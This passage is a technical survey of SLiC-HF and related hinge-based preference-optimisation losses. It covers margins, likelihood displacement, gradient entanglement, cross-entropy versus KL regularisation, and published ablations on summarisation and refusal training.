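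Liu and colleagues collected human ratings only for sigmoid-norm and hinge-norm, so the ratings can't settle whether the raw hinge over-optimised. For each loss, raters compared outputs from models trained on the three sources of pairs. On Reddit with hinge-norm, they chose the model trained on rejection samples 46% of the time, the one trained on direct pairs 21%, and the one trained on SFT samples 11%. All three automatic judges had ranked SFT samples above direct pairs, so none of them can safely replace human raters here. The evidence that the raw hinge over-optimised is suggestive, but it comes from runs with a 20-nat target, no reference model and no cross-entropy term, so it is weak evidence about SLiC-HF as published.

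### One name, several losses

The cross-entropy term and the reference model are two ways to restrain training. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) contrasts SLiC, which adds a supervised loss with weight λ, with its own method, which restrains the model through β and the log-ratio to a reference. A hinge on relative likelihood without cross-entropy is restrained only by the reference model, and the hinge on raw likelihood that Liu and colleagues ran has neither restraint.

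Papers often use the name "SLiC" for a hinge loss on likelihood relative to a reference model. Tang and colleagues apply it to max(0, 1 − βρ), noting that the original also has a supervised component that they do not discuss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) use the name the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a relative hinge under the heading "SLiC-HF" and recommends running it with the hinge option of the DPO trainer in TRL, a widely used training library, at β = 0.1. With the usual threshold of 1, that recipe pushes every pair until its log-likelihood margin is 10 nats above the reference model's, and it includes no cross-entropy term, so it does not reproduce SLiC-HF.

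Other recent papers keep the original form. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) writes SLiC-HF as a hinge on raw likelihood plus a likelihood term on the preferred output, and the SLiC baseline in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the supervised term. Deng and colleagues describe the original loss but add that it can be read as a hinge version of DPO. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) clearly distinguishes the two versions, but its experiments use only logistic and squared losses, both with and without a reference model.

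*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) uses both raw and relative likelihood. Its hinge uses the raw log-likelihood averaged per token, with a target margin of 1 nat, or 40 nats in total for two 40-token outputs. Instead of cross-entropy, it adds a smoothed hinge that pushes the preferred output's likelihood above its value under the reference model. This push weakens as the likelihood rises.

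The table lists the version that each of the main comparisons ran, according to the papers' methods sections and appendices.

| Comparison | Hinge | Target margin | Cross-entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2022, comparison of four losses | raw | tuned | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2022, final runs | raw | 10 nats | no, KL regulariser instead |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 (SLiC-HF) | raw | 1 nat | yes |
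| Liu and colleagues, "hinge" | raw | 20 nats | no |
| Liu and colleagues, "hinge-norm" | relative | 20 nats | no |
| Tang and colleagues | relative | 1/β, for a range of β | no |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | relative | 1/β, for seven values of β | no |
| Shi and colleagues | raw, per token | 1 nat per token | no, smoothed hinge relative to the reference instead |
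| Wu and colleagues (RePO) | raw, per token | 0 to 1 nat per token | no |

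## What a satisfied margin leaves uncontrolled

A margin is the difference between two outputs' log-likelihoods, so it stays the same when both rise or fall by the same amount. The hinge term sets a minimum for this difference but not for either log-likelihood. Both outputs can therefore become much less likely while the pair still meets the minimum, and the probability they lose has to go to outputs that no rater compared.

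Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs: the preferred one, the rejected one and another that is absent from the data. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Here are two trained models that both satisfy a target margin of 1 nat:

| Preferred, rejected, other | Margin m | Reverse KL from the start | Forward KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 1.10 nats | 0.08 nats | 0.09 nats |
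| 0.03, 0.01, 0.96 | 1.10 nats | 0.74 nats | 1.36 nats |

Both models make the preferred output three times as probable as the rejected one, so the hinge loss is zero for both. The first model moved probability from the rejected output to the preferred one, while the second almost always produces the third output. DPO also gives both models the same loss, 0.29 at β = 1, even though it compares them with a reference model. The SFT model's margin is zero here, so ρ equals m.

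The reverse KL has two parts, and the hinge controls only one of them, the split between the two compared outputs. If s is their combined probability, the 3-to-1 split contributes 0.13s and the change in s contributes the rest. In the first model s is still 0.60, so the whole 0.08 nats comes from the split. In the second model s has fallen to 0.04, and that fall accounts for 0.73 of the 0.74 nats.

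In a real language model, the two outputs themselves contribute very little to drift. An output of forty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about one in a trillion, so the model could stop producing it altogether with almost no effect on the KL divergence. Drift builds up because the same parameters determine the probability of every output, so an update that makes one summary less likely also makes many similar ones less likely. The three outputs in the example are best read as three large groups of similar texts.

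### Many models fit the same pairs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a general version of this argument, adapted from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues. It uses a vector with one entry for every combination of prompt and output, equal to the output's log-likelihood under the model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. Each preference pair is a row with +1 at the preferred output, −1 at the rejected output and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the vector gives ρ, and the loss depends on the model only through these products. Since there are far more possible outputs than pairs, many changes to the vector leave every product unchanged. These changes form the null space of the matrix of pairs.

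The proposition is that infinitely many minimisers of the loss place probability on outputs absent from the data, provided that some null-space change involves only outputs in the data and every prompt has at least one possible output that is absent. The proof starts from any minimiser and applies a null-space change that lowers the likelihood of some output in the data. This leaves the loss unchanged, but the probabilities no longer sum to one. Giving the missing probability to absent outputs restores the sum without changing the loss, because those outputs have zeros in every row.

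The paper treats the first condition as the harder one to meet and illustrates it with contradictory data, in which one rater prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the two are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 0.5 or almost 0. But a single ordinary pair also meets the condition, because lowering both log-likelihoods by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. The contradiction is useful instead because it gives DPO's loss a minimum at a finite margin, whereas on a consistent pair the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

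The hinge reaches its minimum at a finite margin without any contradiction, so the argument applies to it directly. It has more minimisers than IPO because it accepts any margin above the target, while IPO's squared loss fixes the margin at one value. Both losses leave the level free. Using a reference model changes each pair's target but not the null space, so the raw and relative hinges have the same gap.

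This proves only that such solutions exist. The paper uses a toy experiment to test whether training finds them. A small recurrent network picks a path through a decision tree by making three choices in a row, each from three actions, which gives 27 possible paths. The network first learned from three demonstrated paths and then trained on one preference between two of them. The experiment compared DPO, IPO and a relative hinge without a cross-entropy term (labelled SLiC), each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

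All three losses moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference pair, where it tended to collect on a few paths. The two paths in the pair could lose most of their probability. Results varied between runs, and in one DPO run the preferred path kept much of its probability, as expected if the loss does not determine how much that path has. The trends were similar at all three values of β, which for the hinge correspond to targets of 100, 10 and 2 nats, so a modest target did not prevent the problem. The experiment used one pair and a tiny network to deliberately exaggerate the shortage of data, so it shows that gradient descent can find these solutions, but not how far a language model would drift.

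### How lowering one output lowers the other

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why both likelihoods often move together. Let g+ be the gradient of log P(y+) and g− the gradient of log P(y−). For a pair below its target, one step of gradient descent on the hinge with learning rate η changes the parameters by η(g+ − g−). For a small step, the two log-likelihoods change by approximately

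Δ log P(y+) ≈ η(‖g+‖² − g+·g−)

Δ log P(y−) ≈ η(g+·g− − ‖g−‖²)

The inner product g+·g−, which appears in both lines, measures how much the gradients overlap. When it is large, lowering the rejected output's likelihood also lowers the preferred one's, and raising the preferred output's likelihood also raises the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The margin still grows, because its change is η‖g+ − g−‖², which can't be negative.

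For the hinge below its target, as for DPO, the conditions are:

- The preferred output becomes more likely only if g+·g− is less than ‖g+‖².
- The rejected output becomes less likely only if g+·g− is less than ‖g−‖².

The two conditions cannot both fail unless the two gradients are equal. If the first fails, both outputs become less likely, and the rejected one falls further. If the second fails, both become more likely, and the preferred one rises further. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected output often has the larger gradient, so it is more common for both outputs to become less likely.

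Adding a likelihood term to the loss changes the conditions. Yuan and colleagues write SLiC-HF as the raw hinge plus λ log P(y+), to be maximised, so the term acts on the preferred output itself. The weight on g+ increases from 1 to 1 + λ, while the weight on g− stays at 1. The preferred output's likelihood now rises if g+·g− is less than (1 + λ)‖g+‖², which is easier to satisfy. But the rejected output's likelihood falls only if g+·g− is less than ‖g−‖²/(1 + λ), which is harder.

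For example, take ‖g+‖² = 4, ‖g−‖² = 9 and g+·g− = 5. The table gives the changes in units of η:

| λ | Change in log P(y+) | Change in log P(y−) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

With the hinge alone, both the preferred output y+ and the rejected output y− become less likely. Adding the cross-entropy term with a moderate weight λ makes y+ more likely and y− less likely, but a larger λ makes y− more likely too. In the published SLiC-HF loss, the cross-entropy target can be a text other than y+ or y−, so the term's effect on these two outputs depends on how much that text's gradient overlaps with theirs.

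Yuan and colleagues also trained models on the Reddit summarisation data. With DPO, the log-likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred outputs both tended to fall. The preferred output's log-likelihood rose consistently with their version of SLiC-HF, which fits the condition, although the two log-likelihoods still tended to rise and fall together.

The gradient equations also show that, on a single pair, the hinge and DPO both push along g+ − g− and differ only in the weight. With small steps of plain gradient descent, they follow the same path through parameter space at different speeds, so at any given margin they have changed the preferred output's log-probability by the same amount. The hinge's advantage is that it stops at its target margin. In the first row of the table, the preferred output loses a third of a nat for each nat of margin gained. If the gradients kept those proportions,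 a pair starting at zero would lose 0.33 nats on the way to SLiC-HF's target of 1, and 6.7 nats on the way to the 20-nat target that Liu and colleagues used.

At β = 0.1 and ρ = 10, where the relative hinge's gradient becomes zero, DPO's weight is still 0.27, more than half its starting value of 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, identifies the remaining gradient as a source of instability when it comes from "easy negatives", rejected outputs that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. Their loss is small, but the weight often fails to suppress their gradient. A hinge removes that gradient once the pair passes its target, though updates from other pairs can still lower the probability of both outputs.

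### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred outputs while the preference loss falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to outputs that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Some fall in the likelihood of preferred outputs is expected. Developers often train the SFT model, which serves as the reference model, on these outputs, so they resemble its samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that the average fall in their log-likelihood then approximates the forward KL from the reference model to the trained one. Forward KL can't be negative, so under this approximation any drift appears as a fall. In the paper's language-model runs, answers improved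 as the log-likelihood began to fall, then got worse as it fell further.

To see which outputs gain probability, Razin and colleagues studied a simplified case in which each DPO run trained on one prompt and a single pair of one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. They recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

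| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

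The first row is harmless because a "yes" spelled differently has the same meaning. In the other three rows, training a model to choose between two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely.

Razin and colleagues trace this to how a model scores tokens. The network turns the prompt into a vector, called the hidden state, and scores each token by the inner product of the hidden state with that token's own vector. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes much of what "No" means, and the remaining direction may align better with the "Yes" vector than with the "No" vector.

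The theory covers losses that are convex functions of the difference between two log-likelihoods, including SLiC's hinge loss without the cross-entropy term. The experiments used only DPO and IPO, but the hinge pushes a single pair in the same direction, so the same tokens should gain probability until the pair reaches its target margin.

Yuan and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for one-token outputs, that the preferred token always gains probability. They assume that training changes only the last layer, which leaves the hidden states fixed, and that the model starts with a set of equally likely tokens. Razin and colleagues let the hidden states change, as they do when developers train the whole network.

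In longer outputs, the loss can come from tokens that the two outputs share. Yuan and colleagues analyse two outputs that are identical except for one token in the middle, treating the model's token scores as free parameters. After one DPO step:

- Tokens before the difference keep their probability.
- The preferred output's differing token becomes more likely.
- Every token after the difference becomes less likely in the preferred output.

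The last result assumes that the model finds the shared ending more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one. A longer shared ending therefore means a larger total loss. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and adding "based on my judgement" made its likelihood fall further. But the gradient conditions still held in the last two cases, so they wrongly predicted a rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose, so the conditions work better as an explanation than as a precise test.

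More recent measurements show that the fall is uneven across tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and compared each token's log-probability with its value under the reference model. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5 nats, but the largest fall in each output was typically around 10 nats, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely.

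A few such tokens can account for much of the fall in an output's log-likelihood. Im and colleagues argue that this explains how DPO can improve answers while making the preferred ones less likely, because most of the text has hardly changed. They suspect that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient, because the gradient of a log-probability is the probability's gradient divided by the probability. The average log-likelihood of preferred outputs may then overstate how much a model's usual writing has changed, though the model has almost stopped producing the preferred text at those few positions.

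Their remedy is to penalise changes in the pair's total length-normalised probability (s in the three-output example), which the margin does not control. With this penalty and length normalisation, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.7% to 25.0% for the Llama model. The same penalty lowered SimPO's win rate from 26.7% to 25.5%, so keeping the total steady does not always give better answers. They did not test the penalty with a hinge loss.

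Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give another account of which tokens gain, which they call the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on outputs from other sources makes even the desired outputs less likely. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 on the scores lowers the last one. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains, and the middle two lose although the step did not target them. If one of those two belongs to the preferred output, that output becomes less likely too.

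This side effect cancels at the first position where the two outputs differ. They share the same preceding text there, so the push up on one token and the push down on the other have opposite effects on every other candidate token. At later positions the preceding texts differ, so the effects no longer cancel. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* also traces squeezing to the downward pushes. In its analysis of token scores, errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

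Squeezing describes a single update, and a whole training run can look different. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues took answers from the final model and measured whether earlier updates had pushed towards them. They measured the push on preferred outputs separately from the push on rejected ones. For new prompts from the DPO training distribution, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the push on preferred outputs, and the push on rejected outputs did not clearly contribute.

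For prompts from another dataset, the push on rejected outputs worked against the final answers early in training and in favour of them later. Removing this push early in training reduced win rates, so the downward pushes are not purely harmful, and squeezing alone poorly predicts the outcome of a full DPO run. A hinge would change the later phase most, because many pairs would have stopped pushing by then, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

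### Pairs from other models and from the model itself

The choice of pairs affects which outputs a margin constrains. In SLiC-HF, summary length kept growing when the model trained on pairs taken directly from the human preference data, while training on the model's own ranked samples converged. The cross-entropy term did not prevent the growth, since both versions included it.

Zhao and colleagues report these results for the 770-million-parameter model, with human-written summaries as the cross-entropy target in all the SLiC-HF runs:

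| Training | Average words | Preferred to the human-written summary by the ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further supervised training on human-preferred outputs | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| SLiC-HF, direct pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, samples ordered by the reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF, samples ordered by the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The second row suggests that the preferred outputs in the human data were longer than the SFT model's own summaries. Imitating them added about 8 words, while training with the preference loss on the same data added 17. The 41-word figure understates the growth, because Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose a checkpoint where the summaries had lengthened only moderately.

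The free level is a plausible explanation. If the SFT model would rarely write either output of a pair, training can satisfy the margin on those texts while the summaries it does write change in ways the loss doesn't measure. When the pairs are sampled from the model itself, the margin applies to texts it is likely to write, at least at the start of training. This fits what Zhao and colleagues suspected, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The sampled version also had more data, with seven pairs for each of roughly 120,000 posts against about 64,000 human comparisons, and a trained model labeled its pairs.

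Sampling answers from the model does not always prevent displacement, as Razin and colleagues found when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as better than compliance. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

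DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. As with "No" and "Never", the models learned to separate two similar answers, and probability moved to an answer with the opposite meaning. The refusal rate fell whether the models were trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers.

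Razin and colleagues then scored each pair by how similar the hidden states of its two answers were. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead, and raised it more than adding a supervised term did. Training on human-labelled answers from a range of other models also avoided displacement, the reverse of the pattern in SLiC-HF. For this task, how clearly the two answers differed mattered more than which model wrote them.

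## The cross-entropy term as a substitute for the KL penalty

The hinge allows both outputs of a pair to become less likely, so SLiC relies on the cross-entropy term to keep the model near its starting point. In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues compare this term to the KL penalty in the PPO system of Stiennon and colleagues, and add that the cross-entropy term needs no extra copy of the SFT model's weights. But cross-entropy keeps a model close to whatever produced its target texts, which is usually not the SFT model.

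### Cross-entropy is a forward KL plus a constant

Suppose the target texts for a prompt come from a distribution q, and let P be the model in training. Adding and subtracting log q(y) splits the average cross-entropy loss into two parts:

E_q[−log P(y)] = E_q[−log q(y)] + E_q[log q(y) − log P(y)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how varied the target texts are. It does not depend on the model, so the cross-entropy loss and KL(q ‖ P) have the same gradient and the same minimizer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same derivation for supervised fine-tuning.

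For example, suppose a post has only two possible summaries, a good one and a bad one. The SFT model writes each half the time, while human writers choose the good one 70% of the time. Cross-entropy on the human summaries is 0.69 nats for the SFT model and reaches its minimum of 0.61 nats when the model also writes the good summary 70% of the time. The difference of 0.08 nats is KL(q ‖ SFT model). Training on this term alone would therefore move the model away from its starting point.

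The identity holds on average over q, but a summarisation dataset usually has a single reference per post. The loss on that reference is lowest when the model gives it probability 1. The model learns something like q only because it has to fit many posts with the same parameters.

### What each target holds the model close to

| Target text | Distribution q | Where the term's minimum lies |
|---|---|---|
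| Human reference | the human writers | near the SFT model, if it learned from the same references |
| Best of eight SFT samples | SFT samples after selection | about 1.2 nats from the distribution that produced the samples |
| Preferred output | the outputs that raters preferred, often from several models | depends on which models wrote them |
| Random SFT sample | the SFT model | exactly at the SFT model |

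With human references, the cross-entropy term ties the model to the SFT model only indirectly. SFT training minimised cross-entropy on these same texts, so the SFT model is already near the minimum, and moving away from it in most directions raises the loss. The term therefore limits drift only to the extent that the SFT model had converged on the references.

The SFT model generates the best-ranked samples, but choosing the best changes their distribution. In the two-summary example, the best of eight samples is the bad summary only if all eight are bad, which has a probability of 1 in 256. Cross-entropy on these targets is therefore lowest when the model writes the good summary 99.6% of the time, whereas the SFT model writes it 50% of the time.

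*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the best of n samples and the original model. When every output is improbable, the divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 nats for n = 8. The cross-entropy therefore starts about 1.2 nats above its minimum, and minimizing it moves the model away from the SFT model from the first step. Zhao and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens, which favours likely text, so q differs from the SFT model even before selection.

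In their experiments, further supervised training on the best-ranked samples, without the hinge, raised the win rate against the human summaries from 45.0% to 65.4%, as judged by the ranking model. The average summary also grew from 23.6 to 28.3 words. Using the best-ranked samples as the cross-entropy target therefore acts partly as a second preference signal. Using preferred outputs from the human data has a similar effect.

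The cross-entropy term equals the forward KL from the SFT model, apart from a constant, only when its targets are unfiltered samples from that model. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a forward-KL penalty because its fixed training data come from the reference model. SLiC-HF already draws eight samples per post, so it could have used a random one as the target without extra sampling, provided the samples were drawn at normal temperature. Zhao and colleagues considered only human references and best-ranked samples as targets.

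### Three penalties and the drift they detect

The 2022 version of SLiC offered a second regulariser, a KL divergence computed token by token along the reference text. At each position, it compares the trained model's distribution over the next token with the fine-tuned model's, given the reference text so far. The formula that Zhao and colleagues print is

Σ_t P(ȳ_t) · log(P(ȳ_t) / P_ft(ȳ_t))

where ȳ_t is the reference token at position t and P_ft is the fine-tuned model. Read literally, this covers the reference token alone, and it would be lowest when that token had fallen to 1/e, about 37%, of its original probability. The surrounding text describes a distance between distributions, so the formula presumably stands for a sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

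| Penalty | Texts it uses | Extra model in memory | Sampling during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | fixed target texts | none | none |
| Token-level KL of 2022 | fixed reference texts | frozen SFT model | none |
| Reverse KL in RLHF | the trained model's own outputs | frozen SFT model | constant |

The token-level KL penalizes some changes that cross-entropy does not. Suppose the reference token keeps its probability of 0.6, while the other 0.4 moves from sensible synonyms to a nonsense token. Cross-entropy on the reference token stays the same, but the token-level KL rises. The KL is also lowest when the model matches the SFT model, whatever the reference text is.

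Both penalties are computed only at positions that follow reference text. Neither applies to what comes after an opening that no reference uses, or to text the model adds after the point where a reference ends. If the model has learned to write longer summaries, the added length raises the cross-entropy only through the lower probability of stopping at that point. If that probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the cross-entropy rises by 2.3 nats, however long or poor the added text is.

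The reverse KL covers these cases because it is measured on texts that the model itself writes. If a model puts 30% of its probability on texts to which the SFT model gave a total probability of one in a million, and otherwise writes as before, the reverse KL is 3.5 nats. Cross-entropy, even on random samples from the SFT model, rises by only 0.36 nats, because each sample loses just 30% of its probability.

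Forward KL is more sensitive than reverse KL to lost outputs, because only forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability of producing them approaches zero. Cross-entropy therefore makes it easy to detect that a model has stopped producing half of its old outputs, provided the target texts include outputs of the lost type.

Reverse KL can also stay small when a rare output becomes much more likely. An output whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.09 nats. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, calculate that with a reverse KL of ε, the ratio of new to old probability can be as large as exp(ε/π), where π is the output's new probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise warns that limiting the reverse KL does not guarantee a limit on this ratio. A model with a small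 average drift can therefore still become much more likely to produce a rare, dangerous output.

### What the penalties guarantee

Song and colleagues prove that if every reward lies between −R and R, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective has a reverse KL of at most 2R/β from the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so it scores at least −R on the objective. The optimal model must score at least as high, and its expected reward is at most R, so its penalty, β times the KL, is at most 2R. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

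Song and colleagues also show that DPO and IPO have no such limit when the reference model does not cover every possible output. Both losses can be close to their minimum on the data while the reverse KL is infinite. They conjecture that this extends to other methods that train only on fixed pairs.

A similar argument gives SLiC a limit on cross-entropy. If training has not raised the total loss, then λ times the rise in cross-entropy cannot exceed the fall in the hinge loss, and the hinge loss can fall by at most its starting value. The three pairs with margins of −3, 0.9 and 2 have an average hinge loss of 1.37 at δ = 1. The average cross-entropy on the training targets can then rise by at most 1.37 nats at λ = 1. At λ = 0.01 it can rise by 137 nats, which is too loose a limit to restrict the model much. Raising the target margin also loosens the limit, because the hinge loss starts higher.

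The cross-entropy term does not limit the reverse KL for any positive λ. If the trained model assigns 1% of its probability to text that the SFT model would almost never generate, cross-entropy rises by only about 0.01 nats, while the reverse KL can be arbitrarily large. The term is a substitute for a forward-KL penalty, and works well with the right targets, but it cannot provide the guarantee that RLHF gets from its reverse-KL penalty.

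To see what penalising the model's own outputs achieves in practice, Song and colleagues added a reverse-KL term to DPO. During training, their method samples unlabelled outputs from the current model and compares their likelihoods with the reference model's. They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation data, with outputs of at most 53 tokens, and measured the reverse KL after one pass:

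| Model size | DPO | DPO with sampled reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 44.9 nats | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 69.0 nats | 49.0 nats |

The added term reduced drift by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, although DPO already has a reference model in its loss. Song and colleagues did not test a cross-entropy term or a hinge, so it is unclear how much of this reduction SLiC could achieve with its cross-entropy term, which uses fewer computing resources.

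Sampling during training is slow mainly because the steps must run in sequence. The 2020 PPO system generated outputs in batches of 512 and couldn't start a batch until the previous update was finished. SLiC-HF also generates hundreds of thousands of samples, but all of them come from the same fixed model, so many machines can generate them in parallel before training starts. Zhao and colleagues add that the program can encode each post once and reuse the result for all eight samples.

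The token-level KL used in 2022 falls in between. The reference texts and the fine-tuned model never change, so a program could compute the fine-tuned model's probabilities in advance and drop the frozen copy from memory. But with the 96,000-token vocabulary used in 2022, it would have to store 4.8 million numbers for a 50-token summary.

### How the hinge and the cross-entropy term interact

When the target text is the preferred output, both terms act on log P(y+). With g+ and g− for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, one step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

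- (1 + λ)g+ − g− when m < δ,
- λg+ when m > δ.

For any other target, λ multiplies the gradient of log P(y_ref) instead, and the hinge's part is still g+ − g− below the target margin and zero above it. In both cases, the cross-entropy part does not depend on m, so a large margin does not weaken it. Its effect on a token shrinks as that token's probability approaches one.

A pair that has reached its margin may therefore not stay there. In the earlier example, ‖g+‖² = 4, ‖g−‖² = 9 and g+·g− = 5. While the margin is above δ, a step of size η raises log P(y+) by 4λη and log P(y−) by 5λη, so the margin shrinks by λη even though the cross-entropy term trains on the preferred output. Once the margin falls below δ, the hinge adds 3η per step and pushes it back up.

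If the gradients stay the same, the margin eventually hovers around δ, with the hinge active on a fraction λ/3 of the steps. At λ = 0.5 that is one step in six, and both log-likelihoods rise by an average of 1.83η per step. The hinge maintains the gap between them but doesn't constrain their overall level, which the cross-entropy term raises. Above λ = 3, the cross-entropy term would narrow the gap faster than the hinge could widen it, and the pair would never reach its target.

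Liu and colleagues give a related reason for adding cross-entropy in BRIO. Their ranking loss scores a whole summary at once, so large changes to the probabilities of a few tokens can satisfy it. They expected token-level cross-entropy to keep the probability balanced across the sequence. Cross-entropy preserved the model's ability to write summaries even at a hundredth of the ranking loss's weight.

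If every pair stays above its margin, the objective becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the target texts. With best-ranked samples as targets, the model keeps moving towards the best-of-eight distribution. With human references, it resumes the training that produced the SFT model, which can lead to overfitting. Zhao and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint with the lowest perplexity, and therefore the lowest average cross-entropy per token, on validation data. Further training on the same references should therefore improve the fit to those texts but not to new ones. This happens more slowly at their calibration learning rate of 10⁻⁵ than at the 10⁻³ they used for fine-tuning. The token-level KL penalty avoids this problem because it still pulls the model back towards the fine-tuned model when all pairs are above their margins.

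Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, provide evidence from a different loss. They explicitly replaced the reverse KL with cross-entropy on the SFT data, to avoid both sampling and a reference model. Their preference term is −σ(m), which has no fixed target margin but stops pushing on pairs whose margins are far from zero in either direction. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, then trained it on dialogue preferences that had nothing to do with mathematics. These are the shares of problems solved on two mathematics benchmarks:

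| Benchmark | SFT model | DPO | IPO | Cross-entropy on SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

Cross-entropy largely prevented the losses that DPO and IPO caused. The gain on GSM8K over the SFT model suggests that the model also learned more mathematics from the term, as the identity predicts when the SFT model has not fully converged. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated use of the SFT data will lead to overfitting, and they did not test different weights for the term. Their comparison changes the preference loss along with the regulariser, so the results may not be due to the cross-entropy term alone. The term also protects only what the target texts contain, so mathematics problems would do little to preserve, say, the model's ability to translate.

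### What the ablations found

Zhao and colleagues compared regularisers in 2022 using the pairwise hinge, with the same learning rate and target margin in every run. The gains in ROUGE over the fine-tuned model, averaged over four summarisation datasets, were:

| Regulariser | Gain, four datasets | Gain without Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.06% | 3.3% |
| Token-level KL | 4.09% | 3.1% |

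About 85% of the gain remained with no regulariser, and the choice between cross-entropy and KL made little difference. The last column repeats the calculation on three datasets, leaving out Reddit because its scores look unreliable. On Reddit, the runs with no regulariser and with KL have the same three ROUGE scores to two decimals, which may be a copying error. Without Reddit, the regularisers account for a somewhat larger share of the gain, roughly a quarter.

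The fixed settings could also favour one version. A run with no regulariser might do better at a lower learning rate, which limits drift by itself. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the margin in their separate comparison of losses, the hinge with cross-entropy gained 4.27%. That is 0.21 points more than it gained with the fixed settings, a much larger difference than the 0.03 points between cross-entropy and KL.

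The unregularised model's strong performance is surprising, because BRIO found that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate summaries. The two methods differ in length normalisation and in how they select candidates and checkpoints, and neither study isolates the reason for the different results. One guess is that SLiC's runs moved the model less from its starting point.

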